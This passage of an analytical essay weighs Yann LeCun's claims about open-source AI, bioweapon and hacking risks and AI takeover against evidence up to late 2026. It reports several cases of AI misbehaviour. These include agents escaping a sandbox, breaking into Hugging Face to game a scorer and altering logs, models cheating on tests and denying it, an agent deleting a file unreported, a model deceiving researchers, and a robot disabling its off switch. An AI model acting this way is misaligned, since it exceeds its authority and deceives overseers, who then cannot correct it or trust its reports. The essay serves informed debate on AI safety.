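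LeCun's proposed remedy is Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched in April 2026 with him as chief science adviser. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports that the project's chief architect, Christopher Nguyen, appeared with LeCun in Seoul in October. Tapestry uses federated learning, in which each partner trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changed weights. The project merges these into a better shared model and returns it to the partners, who can each adapt it for their own country or industry. Each partner keeps its data, so a government could help train the model on its archives without handing them over.

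On 1 September the project published its first results, from sites in India, Australia and the United States. The method worked, with some difficulties. When the sites merged their weights half as often, the result was about a third worse for the same total amount of training. The Indian site had faster hardware than the Australian one and finished its data first, so it took in only a couple of its partner's updates.

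Another result is a bigger problem for LeCun's argument. After the researchers trained a model further on material from a particular culture, it answered survey questions about values differently, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. This falls short of the diversity LeCun meant. The test was an early one, and the project is now working on the problem, but the result suggests that giving people the means to adapt a model may not be enough to make its behaviour reflect their culture.

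Tapestry plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. A model to compete with the leading ones would come in the summer of 2027 at the earliest, if the partners can find the money, data and computing power.

### Help with biological weapons

Perrigo raised the concern that open release could put powerful tools into the wrong hands. LeCun replied that a new report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had found that current systems do not make it easier to come up with recipes for bioweapons.

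*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and had seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One of the three had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two LLMs from the summer of 2023. Eight experts then scored every plan from 1 to 9 on whether the biology and the operation would work.

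The teams with an LLM averaged 3.30, and those without one averaged 3.52. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If LLMs had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

This finding is weaker than LeCun's "it doesn't". With only twelve teams, the published figures are compatible with anything from LLMs making plans about 1.2 points worse to making them about 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues tested only planning, not laboratory work, and wrote that the teams' own skills probably mattered more than access to an LLM. They also warned that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful. RAND also went further than the data when it announced that LLMs "do not increase the risk" of such an attack. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that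 this might be an overstatement.

The first LLM in the study refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. Safeguards may therefore explain part of the result, and a developer cannot enforce them once it has released the weights. However, the second LLM answered more freely, and teams using it scored lower than those using the first.

By 2025 the leading developers no longer shared LeCun's confidence. In May, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training. In Anthropic's own trial, people using the model had written considerably better plans than people with only the internet. OpenAI took similar steps with its ChatGPT agent in July, and both companies described their measures as precautionary.

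Controlled trials published in early 2026 had mixed results. Scale AI and SecureBio found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that beginners with LLMs did far better than those without on computer-based biology problems. Active Site, a research organisation, tested 153 beginners in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Those with LLMs were no more likely than those without to complete the whole series of tasks, though they did slightly better on most of the individual ones. So LLMs now help beginners with knowledge and planning, but models from mid-2025 gave little or no help with practical skills, and stronger models have come out since.

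LeCun's claim about the systems of January 2024 was roughly right, though he stated it too confidently. It no longer describes the models developers release, and he himself told Perrigo that "future systems are a different story".

### "My good AI against your bad AI"

LeCun argued that if everybody has access to future systems, progress will be as fast as possible and the bad guys will "always trail behind". If somebody does build a dangerous AI, he said, smarter and better-behaved ones will take it down.

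An open release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, so defenders stay ahead only if they have another advantage, such as more people, more computing power or a better, unreleased model. The first two are real advantages. A large software company can run an open model on thousands of chips to look for flaws in its own code, and few criminals can match that. The third comes from developers who keep their models closed.

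The value of these advantages depends on the kind of attack. A software company that finds a flaw can repair every copy of its product, but attackers can learn from the repair where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Browser makers can respond by delivering fixes faster, but defenses against biological attacks can't be delivered as quickly. Mouton and colleagues note that a university laboratory could recreate a dangerous virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine against it can cost more than $1 billion. A good AI might design the vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people.

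LeCun compared the good AIs to police and armies. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have if AI were open. LeCun answered that anyone in the United States can buy a gun. "And that's going well?" Perrigo asked, and LeCun said guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI was.

LeCun's reply described the present, although Perrigo had asked about the future. He could have given a better answer by arguing that police don't need to be the only people with weapons if they are much stronger than any criminal, and that whoever controls the largest data centres could have a similar advantage in AI. That advantage would work against crimes that can be stopped while under way, but would do little against an attack that needs to succeed only once. It would also concentrate power in the owners of the data centres, which LeCun and Zuckerberg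 both want to avoid.

Anthropic took the opposite approach to LeCun's in April 2026. It judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for public release and gave it only to selected organisations, so they could find and repair flaws in their software first. The concern had a basis, since AISI counts the model's results among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. However, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found the improvement clearer in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

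The head start was short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a comparable jump in the same month, and in June Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. If open models are six to seven months behind in hacking, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview was due in October or November, without enforceable safeguards. AISI cautions that open developers may not match such a large jump on the usual schedule.

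Withholding a model can therefore give defenders some months that immediate open release cannot. In Anthropic's case, it also left the company to decide who received the model. A hospital or government not on the company's list had to wait for others to repair the software it used, which is the kind of dependence on a single company that LeCun objected to.

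## Whether AI threatens human survival

After asking about people who might misuse open models, Perrigo asked why LeCun dismissed the danger from AI itself. LeCun gave several reasons, some of which count only against an overnight takeover. Many researchers worry more about a slower loss of control, in which people hand over more and more work and decisions to systems that don't quite do what their users want, until nobody can take the decisions back.

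### The orangutan argument

LeCun told TIME it was a fallacy that an intelligent system will want to take control. He said the smartest people are rarely in charge, and many of them, himself included, do not want to be anyone's boss. In his view, evolution gave some people a drive to dominate because humans live in hierarchical groups. Orangutans are also intelligent, but they live mostly alone, so the drive would be useless to them.

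The biology is a little oversimplified, since adult male orangutans do threaten and fight each other. But the main point, that a brilliant machine need not want power, is right, and some of the best-known writers on AI risk agree with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His argument also implies that such a machine need not care what happens to people.

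Perrigo replied that people with the urge to dominate do end up in power, even if they aren't the smartest. This matters for AI because there will be many systems. If most are harmless but a few seek control, the level of danger depends on those few, unless the others can stop them, as LeCun expects. LeCun did not answer Perrigo's other claim, that humans are the dominant species because orangutans lack ambition.

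The recent history of orangutans weakens LeCun's example, because it shows that a more capable species can do enormous harm to another just by pursuing something else. *Global Demand for Natural Resources Eliminated More Than 100,000 Bornean Orangutans* (Voigt et al., 2018) estimates the losses between 1999 and 2015. The people responsible mostly wanted timber, farmland, palm oil or meat, and probably few of them wanted to rule over apes.

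### Goals that people set

LeCun then argued that AI systems will be "subservient to us" because people set the systems' goals. He said it would be stupid to build in a goal of domination, and that nobody would buy a system that had one.

One answer to this is the theory of instrumental goals, which are goals a system pursues because they help with the goal it was given. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal has reasons to protect itself and to gather resources, and Bostrom developed the idea. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the example of a robot that fetches coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

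Suppose the robot gets 1 point for delivering the coffee and nothing otherwise, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.95 if it leaves its off switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first. A robot that only maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or a wish for power.

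LeCun debated this example with Russell online in 2019. He replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that any sensible designer would add safeguards to the objective. Short, limited tasks do give a system less reason to hold on to power than open-ended ones. Safeguards can also help. If the designer takes away 0.1 points for disabling the switch, the robot's expected score for doing so is only 0.9, so it leaves the switch alone.

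But the safeguard can easily fail. If the chance of being switched off rises to 20%, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 points, so disabling it, worth 0.9, is again the better plan. If the designer makes the penalty enormous, the robot might lock the kitchen door instead, which keeps people away from the switch without breaking the rule.

The example shows that a system can have a reason to seek control, but not how strong that reason is compared with everything else the system has learned. It also assumes a machine that plans carefully to maximise a score, a description that only roughly fits an LLM.

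LeCun's phrase "we set their goals" also overstates how exact the process is. Developers reward some of an LLM's outputs during training rather than writing goals into it, and the training strengthens whatever earned the reward, including tricks the developers never noticed. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, describes an extreme case in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024). A sufficiently capable system trained on rewards could score highest by taking control of the rewards themselves, and would then have a reason to stop people from taking that control back. Bengio also doubts that the market will prevent this, because companies in a race have reasons to cut corners when the rest of society bears much of the risk.

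### Objectives a system cannot break

In an earlier interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun* (2023), LeCun proposed that engineers hard-wire certain objectives into an AI system so that, while carrying out a task, it "by construction, cannot produce an output" that violates them. He thought designing these guardrails would be easier than people assume because it resembles writing laws for humans.

The proposal depends on the world models that LeCun wants to build. Before acting, the system would predict the result of each possible plan, reject any that would break a guardrail, and choose the best of the rest. Nam reported that LeCun argued in Seoul in October 2026 that a system which can't predict the consequences of its actions can't be made safe. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界, he acknowledged there that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain an LLM completely, and said that checking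 safety constraints before each action would be an improvement. He admitted that this would not be simple to build.

This is the most promising of his arguments, because it would apply to a slow loss of control as well as a sudden one. It would also fix one of the coffee robot's problems, because no number of points could outweigh a hard constraint. The robot would leave the switch alone even if somebody was almost certain to use it.

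The objection that an AI system could find loopholes in its guardrails is harder to answer. Russell makes a similar point about tax law in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Legislators have spent centuries closing loopholes, and clever people keep finding new ones. Laws also rely on courts, which can decide that somebody has broken the spirit of a rule, and on police who are collectively stronger than the offender. A guardrail in code has to work without either. LeCun's approach to safety also needs a better world model, which makes a system better at finding plans that follow the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose.

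In the AI design that LeCun published in 2022, a fixed "intrinsic cost" measures how bad the system's present state is, and a learned "critic" predicts future costs. The system chooses actions that keep the predicted cost low. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make such a system care about people. The critic is also a problem because it learns from experience and may judge an unfamiliar situation quite differently from how the designers would.

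In an August 2025 LinkedIn post, LeCun named empathy and submission to humans as two of the guardrails he wants. These are sensible choices, but a programmer still has to turn "empathy" into something a machine can compute, and Byrnes says that step is missing. The proposal also doesn't fit easily with LeCun's view that powerful models should be open, since users could try to remove the guardrails.

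Nobody has yet built a highly capable system with guardrails of this kind, so no experiment has tested whether LeCun or Byrnes is right.

### Making AI like an airliner

LeCun also told Perrigo that making AI safe would be a "long, arduous process" of designing more and more powerful systems, each with its guardrails. In 2023 he had compared this process to aviation, saying that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without testing, and hoped that it didn't blow up. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering, and he expected the same of AI.

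TIME added an editor's note to this answer, pointing out that thousands of passengers had died over the years in the trial and error that led to today's aviation safety.

Deaths in plane crashes don't invalidate the comparison with AI, because people accepted them and flying became very safe. But people could learn from each crash because the damage was limited. A crash kills the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, and investigators then study the wreckage and tell manufacturers what to change. People can learn the same way from AI failures that they survive and understand, but not from a failure that leaves nobody able to correct it.

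Testing an AI agent also differs from testing a jet engine, because an agent can take account of how people are checking it. Some agents have tampered with the records of what they did.

If AI progress is gradual, LeCun's argument rules out an overnight takeover, but it is much weaker against a loss of control that is also gradual. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how AI could replace people as workers, officials and soldiers one step at a time, without any machine rebelling or any sudden catastrophe. Governments and companies listen to people partly because they need them, and would have less reason to listen as that need declined.

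Gradual progress gives people time to notice problems, but how much this helps depends on whether they act. Bengio argues in his 2024 essay that governments should start work on laws and treaties well before the danger arrives, because these take many years to prepare.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse part of the incident. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the groups found about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. They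 also altered records of their actions to hide the cheating.

LeCun told Forlini in an interview published on 1 October that he has "zero concerns" about such incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed-off environments that should have contained the agents.

He has a good case about the sandboxes. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and admitted that earlier warning signs could have led to a faster response. The models were also running without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products. Better containment and monitoring would probably have prevented the attack or stopped it early.

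LeCun's claim that the agents did what they were asked is less convincing. OpenAI said the behaviour was unintended, but it left the exact instructions out of its August report, so outsiders can't compare them with what the agents did. If he means that the agents were pursuing the score they had been told to pursue, he is probably right, but then they resemble Russell's coffee robot. Somebody gave them an ordinary goal, and they broke into another company because it seemed useful for reaching that goal. This is close to what the theory of instrumental goals predicts, and it happened without any desire to dominate.

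METR treats the agents' reasons for acting as a problem in their own right. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes its proposal that companies log cases in which agents act against their developers' intentions and investigate the most serious in depth. LeCun's reading implies that a company needs stronger containment, while METR's implies that it also needs to find out why the agents tried to get past it, because an agent with access to someone's email and bank account is useful only because it works outside any sandbox.

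The break-in was an extreme case, but smaller violations are common. The UK's AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks with clear rules, and all five cheated at least once (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most would not admit it when asked. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, cheating in 7.8% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 14.1% (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高*). AISI cautioned that cheating doesn't imply a human-like intent to deceive, and said the behavior depends heavily on how developers train a model.

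In December, the security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The figures below come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

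| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These numbers give LeCun's view some support. Some of the most capable models cheated least, and Google's models differ from one another by a factor of almost eight, so cheating does not necessarily come with intelligence, and it looks like engineers can reduce it. But companies released Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which each cheated in at least half of the runs, and this counts against his confidence that nobody would buy a badly behaved AI. Even a rate of 0.8% means cheating in one run in 125, although scenarios designed to reveal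 cheating may produce more of it than everyday work does.

InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August, which found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. If that result holds generally, cheating on a small task is a useful warning, even if it seems far from a loss of control.

OpenAI acted on a warning of this kind in September, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due in October and could do more complex work with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task and at reporting what it had done. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it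 lied* (2026) adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

This was much like the process LeCun had described to Perrigo. Engineers tested a system, found a fault and kept the system off the market, and the next Astra model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. But the withheld model had behaved worse than the older one in those tests, so safety doesn't improve automatically with each version. The decision to withhold it was also OpenAI's own, and came two months after a public embarrassment.

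"Subservient" is the wrong description of the AI systems people use now. Agents have exceeded their authority, hidden that they had done so and denied it. LeCun could fairly answer that these agents are LLMs, which he never thought controllable, and that he was predicting how better-designed systems would behave. However, companies are already giving LLM agents more independence, while his alternative is still at the research stage.

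The incidents provide much less evidence about extinction. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get a good score on one test, and OpenAI traced the attack to them within two weeks of its start. Nothing in the published findings suggests that they had a lasting plan or could have resisted people trying to stop them. A system would need both a lasting plan and that ability to threaten humanity. The evidence from 2026 bears on whether AI systems might act against people's wishes, but it doesn't settle whether they could ever do so on a scale that people couldn't reverse.

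### Where the experts stand

LeCun's view has changed little since 2024. In Seoul, he called the idea of AI taking over the world science fiction and said current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, according to 박. He added that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place. He is probably right about current AI, but few people who worry about extinction think today's models could cause it. Perrigo pointed out in 2024 that an AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous, because people can do harm by misusing a stupid one.

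LeCun also told Forlini that many people in AI safety have an agenda, and that followers of effective altruism, a philosophical movement concerned with AI risk, suffer from "paranoia" inside the AI companies. Even if he is right about their state of mind, that has no bearing on whether their arguments are sound.

Bengio and Hinton disagree with LeCun. In September, Bengio said that humanity is "losing control" of AI and called autonomous agents the central threat (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Hinton said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that people do not know how to keep it under control (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). The same article quotes another speaker, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, who saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within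 the next three years". It describes a worry that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

Other LLM sceptics are closer to LeCun. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses extinction by 2030 as a fantasy, though he thinks AI is already causing real harm. Most researchers are somewhere in between. In the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance that AI leads to human extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent, at 5%. That is low enough for LeCun to call the outcome unlikely, but far higher than the risk of death people accept when they board a plane.

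When TIME asked LeCun in 2023 why he and Hinton disagreed, he said that Hinton rated the intelligence of LLMs more highly than he did and was more optimistic about how they might lead to human-level AI. If that explains the disagreement, LeCun should have moved some way towards Hinton's view after the mathematics of 2026, because it came from systems that he had said couldn't reason or invent.
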